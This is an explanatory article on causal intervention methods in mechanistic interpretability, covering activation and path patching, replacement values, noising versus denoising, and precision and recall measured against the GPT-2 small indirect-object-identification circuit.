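# Choosing causal interventions in mechanistic interpretability: precision against coverage

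## What interventions on a model measure, and what precision and coverage mean

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the network processes an input, lets the computation finish, and records how the output changes. Different methods of intervening often identify different parts of the same network. Some identify only a handful of parts and miss others that matter, while others find more of the mechanism but also include unrelated parts. The choice of method depends largely on which error matters less for the question being studied.

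### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer adds to. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The MLP block then works on each position separately. A neuron is a single number inside an MLP block, though some papers use the word for one coordinate of any internal vector. A part's activations are the values it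 takes on a given input. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable next tokens.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. It is much smaller than current models, but one of its behaviours has an unusually detailed explanation, which makes it a convenient running example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher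 logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### Why finding a concept does not show that the model uses it

One way to study such a behaviour is to look for the relevant information inside the model. Researchers can do this with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the information may be there by coincidence, with nothing later in the computation depending on it.

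Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How much the predictions depended on a property did not correlate with how well a probe could read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the objects' tokens flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

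Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured this gap more recently in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. They then removed groups of features while the model, under instructions to deceive, judged factual statements. Removing features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's output changed about 6% of answers, against 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked high for both changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed. The researchers had chosen this last group partly for its influence on the output, so its larger effect is unsurprising. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The 6% figure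 is more informative, because it means that most of what the probe relied on made little difference to the answers.

A claim that an attention head mediates a behaviour needs an experiment that changes the head. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about the field's vocabulary in general. Saying that a circuit "computes" something or that a feature "controls" something is already a causal claim. Interventions show that a part influences the output but not what information it carries, and a probe may still be useful for that.

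### Total effect, indirect effect and logit difference

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define interventions formally in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the network as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from the others. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables with constants and leaves the other rules unchanged. In activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention, each constant is the value the variable has on a different input.

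For IOI this takes three runs of the model. The base input is the sentence about John giving Mary a drink. The source input is the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right continuation becomes "John". The researcher runs the source input and saves the activations, runs the base input normally, and then runs the base input again while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The model recomputes everything after that component as usual. The researcher can therefore observe both outcomes for the same input, as Vig and colleagues note, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

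To measure the result, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the difference between two logits, here written z:

z = logit of the source answer − logit of the base answer

In the example this is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". The total effect is the change in z when the whole input changes:

total effect = z(source input) − z(base input)

The indirect effect of a component is the change in z when the input stays the same and only that component takes its source value:

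indirect effect = z(base input, component at its source value) − z(base input)

As a made-up example, suppose z is −3.5 on the base input and +3.5 on the source input, so the total effect is 7. If patching one head moves z from −3.5 to −1.4, the head's indirect effect is 2.1, or 30% of the total. The direct effect is the change in z when the input changes but the component stays at its base value.

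These quantities come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, and Vig and colleagues applied them to language models. In their illustration, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects their health. The drug thus has an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a network, a head or neuron plays the role of the aspirin. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". After this prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". When "man" replaced "nurse", it gave "he" 13.1 times the probability of "she".

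They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, about 92.6 in this case, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz would take the difference of logits. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write the indirect effect as the original value minus the patched one, which reverses the sign. Checking each paper's convention before comparing their numbers avoids confusing these measures.

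A good reason to prefer logits to probabilities as a scale is that the residual stream is a sum of what the components write to it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues that a component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. It cannot easily add a fixed amount to a probability, because the same increase of 2 in a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the effect of a component that only detects that some name should come next.

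The logit difference can change because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell, and this ambiguity can lead to false findings. A patch that damages the model and pushes its predictions towards uniform will shrink a large gap between two names and look like a meaningful effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

### Precision and recall against a reference set

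Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads whose replacement changed the logit difference. They arrived at a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. It has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. One group detects that "John" has occurred before, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. The other heads support these jobs, lower the correct answer's logit, or act as backups.

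A list like this makes it possible to score other methods. Take an invented case in which a new method flags 30 heads, 20 of them among the 26:

| Invented example | In the reference set | Not in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the method | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 108 |

Precision is the share of flagged heads that belong to the reference set, here 20/30, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference set that the method flagged, here 20/26, or 0.77. Judging a method takes both numbers, because a method that flags all 144 heads has perfect recall but a precision of 0.18, and a method that flags only one correct head has perfect precision but a recall of 0.04.

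The list of 26 heads also comes from interventions, and nobody has an independent list of what GPT-2 small uses to check it against. Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads. Removing all MLP blocks after the first made the task impossible, so the full mechanism must include parts that their list leaves out. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, chosen as the eight with the most direct influence on the output after the main heads were removed, so the total depends on where they set that cut-off. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the two still behaved alike for most choices of heads. A deliberate search for bad cases, however, found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, which is 87% of the model's original score.

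Errors in the reference set carry over into every score that relies on it. If five of the ten "false" heads in the example turned out to play a part, the reference set would grow to 31, precision would rise to 0.83 and recall to 0.81, with no change in the method. A method that intervenes much as Wang and colleagues did will also tend to agree with their results for that reason alone. Precision and recall in this field therefore measure agreement with earlier findings, and their reliability depends on whether those findings are correct.

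### Components, concepts and inputs

The trade-off so far concerns which components a method implicates. Researchers like short lists because people can understand them, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, warns that forcing an explanation to be sparse may cut out components that belong to the mechanism but do not fit the pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that an analysis can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute.

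A large effect does not show that an intervention covers every component involved. Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 attention heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect on gender bias of intervening on all 144. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the total even when others also take part.

The trade-off also arises inside a single activation, where many concepts are present and a researcher wants to change only one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness as how fully an intervention changes the concept it targets, and selectivity as how little it changes other concepts. Its example is a sentence about "the boy with the keys", in which the verb must agree with "boy". An intervention that switches the subject from singular to plural should leave "keys" plural.

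To measure this they train separate "validation" probes, which estimate from the altered activation how probable each value of each concept is. With the total variation distance, which for two possible values is just the difference in probability, they define:

completeness = 1 − distance(probe's estimate for the target concept, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − distance(estimate for another concept after, estimate before) / largest possible distance

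Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after the intervention the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the subject, so completeness is 0.9. If the estimated probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.76, selectivity is 1 − 0.19/0.95, or 0.8. Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, here 0.85, and compare it to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in the same way. The combined score has to be low when either measure is low, because an intervention that does nothing is still perfectly selective.

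Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain the tradeoff in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A more powerful intervention may change the target more fully, but it may also change other things, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output. Completeness is measured with validation probes, so a high score shows that a classifier can find the new value in the activation, but not that the later layers respond to it.

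Coverage and precision differ from two similar terms in related work, completeness and selectivity. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains all the components that the model uses for the task, which they test by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model. Completeness in this sense is a property of a list of components, close to recall, and is unrelated to how fully an intervention changes one concept. Hewitt and Liang, in their work on probes, define selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real property and its accuracy on a nonsense one.

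A method can do very well on coverage and fail on precision. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer reproduces the total effect exactly, because everything that reaches the output passes through that point. But the researcher learns nothing about which heads or which concept produced the effect.

Coverage includes both recall over components and the range of inputs for which a finding holds. Activation patching compares particular pairs of inputs, so it can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that handle language. We can't infer from either result how the model handles prompts of another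 form.

In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the middle of the prompt so that the indirect object ("Mary"), like the subject ("John"), appeared twice before the model had to name it. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. When the indirect object was repeated, some of the circuit's heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happened in the sentences the researchers had used to build their explanation.

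## Choosing the unit: layers, heads, neurons or paths

Wang and colleagues used attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects. They could instead have used whole layers, single neurons, or the connections between components. The choice of unit determines how many experiments a study needs and what a large effect means.

### Layers

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so testing each one takes little compute. Researchers usually patch the residual stream after a layer. But if they copy it from the source run at every token position, the base run gives the source answer whichever layer they choose, because later layers compute everything from the residual stream and nothing of the base input remains in it. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect at every layer, so this test gives no reason to prefer one layer to another. Mueller and colleagues call a full layer a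 causal bottleneck for this reason.

Patching a single position can be informative because the other positions keep their base values. In the running example, the base and source inputs differ only in the name of the person who gives the drink. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at that name, so patching there gives the total effect, while patching the last position, where the model predicts the next name, gives zero. After the last layer, the results are reversed because the model takes its prediction from the last position only. The information must have moved in between, and a researcher can follow it by patching one position at a time at each layer. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that attend from the last position to the repeated name, so much of the shift probably happens there.

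A large effect at one position means that later layers use information held there at that depth. It doesn't show which component wrote the information, or which of the many things encoded in that activation mattered.

The residual stream carries earlier information past each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks, so no block is a bottleneck, and patching one block's output at every position may have a large effect or none. A small effect for one block is weak evidence that the model can do without blocks of that kind. GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they removed all of those later blocks together.

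### Heads and neurons

Heads are a popular middle option between layers and neurons. GPT-2 small has only 144 of them, and because heads move information between positions, finding one that matters gives a clue to the information's route. Sometimes a few heads are enough to preserve most of a behaviour. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They let two heads process the real number and gave the other 142 a different one. By their measure, which is based on the model's prediction error, this preserved 72.8% of the behaviour. Doing the same with eight heads preserved 98%. All the MLP blocks stayed in place, so the result concerns only which heads matter.

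A positive result for a head shows that its output contributes to the behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that the head is specialised for that behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI in the larger GPT-2 Medium with a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. They took the top 2% of heads for each task, 32 heads in total, and 25 of these were important for both. Many of the shared heads copy an item from earlier in the prompt, either a name or a colour, so it would be a mistake to call them "IOI heads". Merullo and colleagues caution that there is no exact way to quantify overlap, and that a high overlap isn't inevitable. For example, the heads that GPT-2 small uses to compare years barely overlap with those it uses for IOI.

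A head can also do unrelated jobs, which researchers call polysemanticity, a term they also use for neurons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a head in a small two-layer transformer that performed induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Newport Folk" has appeared once, a second "Newport" makes "Folk" more likely. The same head also raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, regardless of what came before them.

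A head's output may carry several pieces of information even when the head has only one job. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether these heads pass on the name itself or its position. Patching from an ordinary source sentence would have changed both at once, so they built source sentences that changed one and kept the other, and patched in the four heads' outputs from each. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the name was random but its position was right, and to −0.99 when the position was wrong but the name was right. The outputs therefore carry both the name and its position, and the position matters more.

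Neurons are much smaller units. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each MLP block, or 36,864 in total, and each activation is a single number. Changing that number still often affects more than one concept. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so a neuron often responds to several of them. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Patching it would affect all three, and a change in the output wouldn't show which one the model had been using. Some neurons are more selective, such as those that other researchers found to control tense, gender or number in a translation model.

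Conversely, one concept may be spread over many neurons, each with a small effect. Testing neurons in groups would address this, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 36,864 neurons form about 679 million pairs and 2^36,864 − 1 groups of any size. Researchers can build a group greedily, adding the most useful neuron at each step, or just take the neurons with the largest individual effects. Mueller and colleagues note that neither shortcut is guaranteed to find the best group. Groups also don't solve polysemanticity, because the concept may correspond to a weighted combination of neurons that are each involved in other concepts too.

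### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything that later uses its output. If a head in layer 8 has a large effect, it may be contributing to the answer directly, or it may be changing what later heads do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish patching a component (a node in the network's graph) from patching a connection between two components (an edge). Patching an edge sends the changed value only to the component at its receiving end.

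Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or one of the inputs to a later head. A head has three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. The match between the query at one position and the keys at others sets the attention weights, and the values are the content that the head mixes. The method takes four runs:

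1. Run the source input and save the activations.
2. Run the base input and save the activations.
3. Run the base input again with the sender at its source value and all other heads frozen at their base values. Recompute the MLP blocks and normalisation steps, and record the value that the receiver would have.
4. Run the base input once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after it as usual and measure the logit difference.

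The frozen heads in the third run are what isolate the connection. If the sender normally affects the receiver through some third head, that route is closed, because the third head keeps its base output. In the fourth run nothing after the receiver is frozen, so the change can spread from there to the output. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. (In the mediation analysis described earlier, "direct effect" meant the effect of the input that bypasses a component. Here it means the part of a component's own effect that bypasses other heads.)

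For IOI, this procedure identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the right name's logit. Wang and colleagues then made the queries of those three heads the receiver and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four connections at once made the later heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Ordinary activation patching might have flagged the same four heads, but it would not have shown that they work by changing where the later heads attend.

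Whether a connection counts as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP blocks, so their "direct" connections include routes through these blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how the model completes a range of years, treats MLP blocks as receivers. It traces the behaviour back from the logits to MLP blocks 8 to 11 and one head, and then to the components that feed each block. Path patching isolates a route, but the sender's whole output travels along it, so path patching alone would not have separated the name from its position in the experiment above.

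Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to complete paths from input to output, and their test of the standard explanation of induction shows how much a short list of paths can miss. In that explanation, one head records which token came before each token, and a second head uses that record to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies what followed. They fed the real text to the paths in this explanation and different text to all other paths through their model's two induction heads. The explanation scored 28.2%, where 0% means doing no better than if those heads had received only the different text. The score rose to 48.6% when they included paths through other first-layer heads at the same positions, and to 55.2% when they let the match depend on the last three tokens instead of one. The induction heads also repeat earlier tokens regardless of context, and adding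 the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

Even a score of 100% would show only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to predict the result even though the other voters also took part.

### What the finer question costs

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges if the nodes are its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output, according to *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025). Edges outnumber nodes by about 200 to 1 because each node can connect to every later one, and each connection into a head comes in three versions, one each for the query, key and value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that 28,512 of the edges run from one head to another.

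These figures do not distinguish between token positions. Counting each position separately raises the number of edges to about 590,000 for IOI sentences, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), and to more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

| What the researcher tests | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 12 |
| Attention and MLP blocks | 24 |
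| Attention heads | 144 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| Edges, all positions together | 32,491 |
| Edges, each position separately (IOI) | about 590,000 |
| Paths from input to output, with blocks as the units | about 16.8 million |

With 24 blocks there are 2^24 paths, since a path can go through or skip each block. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes testing them all impractical.

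With 200 pairs of inputs, patching every head takes 28,800 altered runs. Path patching takes two altered runs per edge for each pair, or about 13 million to cover every edge. Wang and colleagues worked backwards, so they only had to test connections into heads they had already identified. This takes fewer runs but can reduce recall, because it would miss a head that acts only through components they had passed over. Automated methods search the edges with less compute, but they rely on approximations.

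Most edges probably matter little. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a statistical test of all 28,512 head-to-head edges in GPT-2, with a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the edges selected. Only 1,051 edges (3.7%) passed. Head 11 in layer 4, which Wang and colleagues had also identified with path patching, was the strongest sender into the keys of every induction head.

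Rewriting a circuit of components as a circuit of edges requires further decisions about which edges to include. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a 262-edge version of the circuit that compares years. Connections from every earlier component to the queries of certain heads would have made up more than half of the circuit, so the researchers kept only those from early MLP blocks. Any recall score measured against those 262 edges depends partly on that choice.

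### Are finer units better?

Mueller and colleagues argue that finer units tend to do better on sparsity (using as little of the network as possible) and selectivity (explaining the behaviour of interest and little else). Coarser units tend to do better on generality (explaining a broad range of data) and are easier to search. The counts above support the point about search, at least for units built into the network.

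In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) searched for sparse circuits in GPT-2, using a single optimisation to decide which blocks, heads and neurons to keep. For IOI, they could replace half of the MLP blocks and 73.6% of the MLP neurons with activations from a misleading input, and the model still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. Half of the blocks contain only half of the neurons, so nearly half of the neurons in the remaining blocks were also dispensable. A search over blocks alone would have counted those neurons as part of the mechanism.

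This sparsity reduced faithfulness. An earlier method that removes edges kept every MLP block and was about as accurate, at 95.2%, but its predictions over the whole vocabulary stayed closer to the original model's. The KL divergence from the original, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.169 for the edge method and 0.466 for Haider and colleagues' method. On the year-comparison task the two were almost equal, at 0.044 and 0.048. The methods also differ in how they search, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole gap.

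The evidence on generality is more mixed. The induction experiment fits the claim, since the shortest list of paths covered the least behaviour. The heads that IOI shares with the coloured-objects task also fit it, because the same description of a head was useful for both tasks. But whole layers are general partly for the trivial reason that all information passes through them.

Selectivity is the weakest part of the ranking. Mueller and colleagues say that individual neurons, though among the smallest units available, are often not selective. They add that researchers seldom measure selectivity and tend to assume that a sparse and faithful explanation will also be selective, an assumption that still needs testing. They rate directions in activation space highest for selectivity. These directions combine many neurons, and researchers usually have to learn them from data. Learning them can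 pick up patterns that the model doesn't use, a risk that heads and neurons avoid because they are already part of the network.

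## Choosing the replacement value and the direction of the patch

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they need a new value for it. Some values delete the unit's information about the input, others swap one piece of information for another, and most also have side effects. Researchers also have to decide whether to insert the new value into a run in which the model shows the behaviour or one in which it doesn't.

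### Six replacement values

In the table below, A(x) is the component's activation on the base input x, and x′ is another input drawn at random from a dataset. M(x, a) is the model's output on x with the component set to a, M(x) is the model's normal output on x, and L measures how far apart two outputs are.

| Replacement | New value a | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None |
| Dataset mean | average of A(x′) over the dataset | Unlabelled inputs |
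| Random resample | A(x′) for one random x′ | Unlabelled inputs |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + random noise with mean zero | An estimate of how much activations vary |
| Minimal pair | A(x with one property changed) | Matched pairs of inputs |
| Optimal constant | the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) | Unlabelled inputs and a short training run |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but it has no special meaning for most activations, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 9 for half of the prompts and 11 for the other half. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained on values near 10. Setting the output to zero removes both this information and the constant part of 10. A large effect may therefore be a false finding that shows only that the later layers depend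 on a value near 10.

The mean avoids this problem. Replacing the output with 10 removes the difference between prompts and keeps what they have in common. But a component with the same output on every prompt in the dataset will show no effect, even if the model can't do the task without it. The result therefore depends on the dataset. A mean over IOI sentences keeps anything that all IOI sentences share, such as a signal that a name should come next, while a mean over general text would remove much of this shared information.

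A random resample is always a value that the component really produces, but it may carry wrong information. In an IOI sentence about Mary and John, a resampled head may insert a name from another sentence. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component normally supplies. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or give later layers contradictory information of a kind that did not occur in training. Either effect may exaggerate the importance of the information the component carries. Results also vary between resamples, so researchers need to average over many.

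Gaussian noise is added to the original value, so how much information it removes depends on how large the noise is. Researchers usually add it to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of a few important tokens and let the model compute the rest. With too little noise, the model may still recover the answer, and researchers will miss important components. Heimersheim and Nanda say this can happen at a noise level only slightly below the usual one. Too much noise can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the question.

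A minimal pair replaces only the information that differs between its two inputs. It is the most targeted of the six, but also the hardest to prepare. The two prompts usually have to be the same length in tokens and match at all but a few positions. As Li and Janson observe, people have to design new pairs for each task, and some general behaviours may have no suitable pair. The replacement value may also carry useful information, because the changed input still shares most of its words with the original.

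Li and Janson propose the optimal constant as an alternative. They start from the mean and use gradient descent to find the single value that does the least damage on average across the task's inputs. Like zero, the mean and a random resample, this value doesn't depend on the current input, so it can't carry information about what distinguishes that input from others. No other replacement of this kind can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage under the other three comes from spoofing. But the optimal constant, like the task mean, can still supply whatever all the task's inputs have in common and so hide the components that normally supply it.

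### Noising and denoising

A clean input is one on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input is an altered version on which it doesn't. Noising uses the clean input as the base and copies in activations from the corrupted run to see which patches break the behaviour. Denoising uses the corrupted input as the base and copies in activations from the clean run to see which patches restore it. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation usually alter a clean run, so researchers interpret their results as they would those of noising.

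Heimersheim and Nanda use a small circuit to show that patching in the two directions can identify different components. Components A and B each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A third component, C, takes both outputs as input, and the model gives the right answer when C outputs 1. C can be an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either A or B does, or an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both do.

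| Run | A | B | C with an OR gate | C with an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A only | 0 | 1 | 1, no effect | 0, effect |
| Noising B only | 1 | 0 | 1, no effect | 0, effect |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A only | 1 | 0 | 1, effect | 0, no effect |
| Denoising B only | 0 | 1 | 1, effect | 0, no effect |

With an OR gate, noising A or B alone has no effect, while denoising either one alone does. With an AND gate, the results are reversed. Patching C has an effect in every case. In transformers, a head and its backup resemble an OR gate, while a head that needs an earlier head's output to work resembles an AND gate.

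An effect under noising shows that a component is necessary for the behaviour on the inputs tested, when everything else has its clean value. An effect under denoising shows that the component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given whatever the corrupted input left intact. Neither implies the other. A null result in one direction doesn't show that the component is uninvolved, since A and B are both involved in every row of the table.

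The word "sufficient" can also overstate what denoising shows. Another invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt has random words instead, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. Denoising the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without the head. Noising would identify the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit rather than the whole circuit.

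When both prompts are ordinary sentences with their own right answers, the direction of a patch is partly a matter of labels. Copying a head's output from the run that ends in "John" into the run that ends in "Mary" noises the answer "Mary" and denoises the answer "John". Two components that form an OR gate for one answer form an AND gate for the other, so relabelling the experiment won't reveal anything it missed. The researcher has to run the reverse patch instead, from the "Mary" run into the "John" run, or patch both components together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes a similar precaution, testing fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions.

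### What a minimal pair leaves out

A patch between two inputs, such as a minimal pair, only reveals components that respond to the difference between them. Components that handle grammar or other shared features drop out of the results, which raises precision but lowers coverage, because some of those components may be essential to the task.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero to make the circuits easier to read. In one task, the model has to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the code defined the variable as a set or a string. The model copies the variable's name to the place where the code defined it, and later uses the name to look up the type. The prompts in each pair used the same name but different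 types, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

They chose mean ablation instead, averaging over all of the pretraining data, and report that it gives much more complete circuits. In early experiments, patching between pairs made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Random resampling was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. The researchers acknowledge that a mean can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, but argue that this should harm performance far more often than help it, so the mean is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

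Choosing a different pair can also recover some of what the first one missed. For the running example, where the names run "Mary and John … John", the options that Heimersheim and Nanda list come to the following:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What differs, and so what patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
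| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the above |

Narrow changes are useful for exploring because they help show what each component tracks. Wide changes are better for testing a finished hypothesis, since they vary everything that the proposed circuit should depend on.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice matters. They took 500 IOI sentences, changed the second "John" to "Mary", and restored the clean output of one head at a time. They flagged a head if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average for all heads. Seven heads qualified, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, so precision was 1.0 but recall was 0.27. The seven included one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output.

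They then kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones. This time they flagged all three heads that copy the name and two that lower its logit. They found none of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, although the first pair had revealed three of them. Together, the two experiments found nine heads, for a recall of 0.35. Part of the shortfall comes from the threshold, which only outliers can pass. Zhang and Nanda also conclude that finding the full circuit took path patching and extensive manual inspection.

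### Gaussian noise against matched prompts

Gaussian noise became popular through a 2022 study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". The largest effects were in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. The researchers called this method causal tracing, although some papers use that term for denoising in general.

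Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much weaker with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. With noise, and with probability as the metric, restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, and patching single layers produced only a weak peak.

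Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks than matched prompts, though. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, matched prompts produced peaks up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. These results show that the methods can disagree, but not that either gives the true location.

The IOI experiments help explain why the two methods disagree. Noise on the second "John" flagged eight heads by the logit difference, again all from the reference list, so the count alone is no reason to reject noise. But a first-layer head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to harm the answer. Zhang and Nanda examined its attention and found that noise had largely wiped out its usual pattern.

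On clean sentences, the heads that copy the name gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers swapped the repeated name, these heads kept the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer these copying heads brought back the full logit difference with swapped names (1.04 times its clean value), but only about half of it with noise (0.49 times). Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend matched prompts where suitable ones exist, and noise otherwise.

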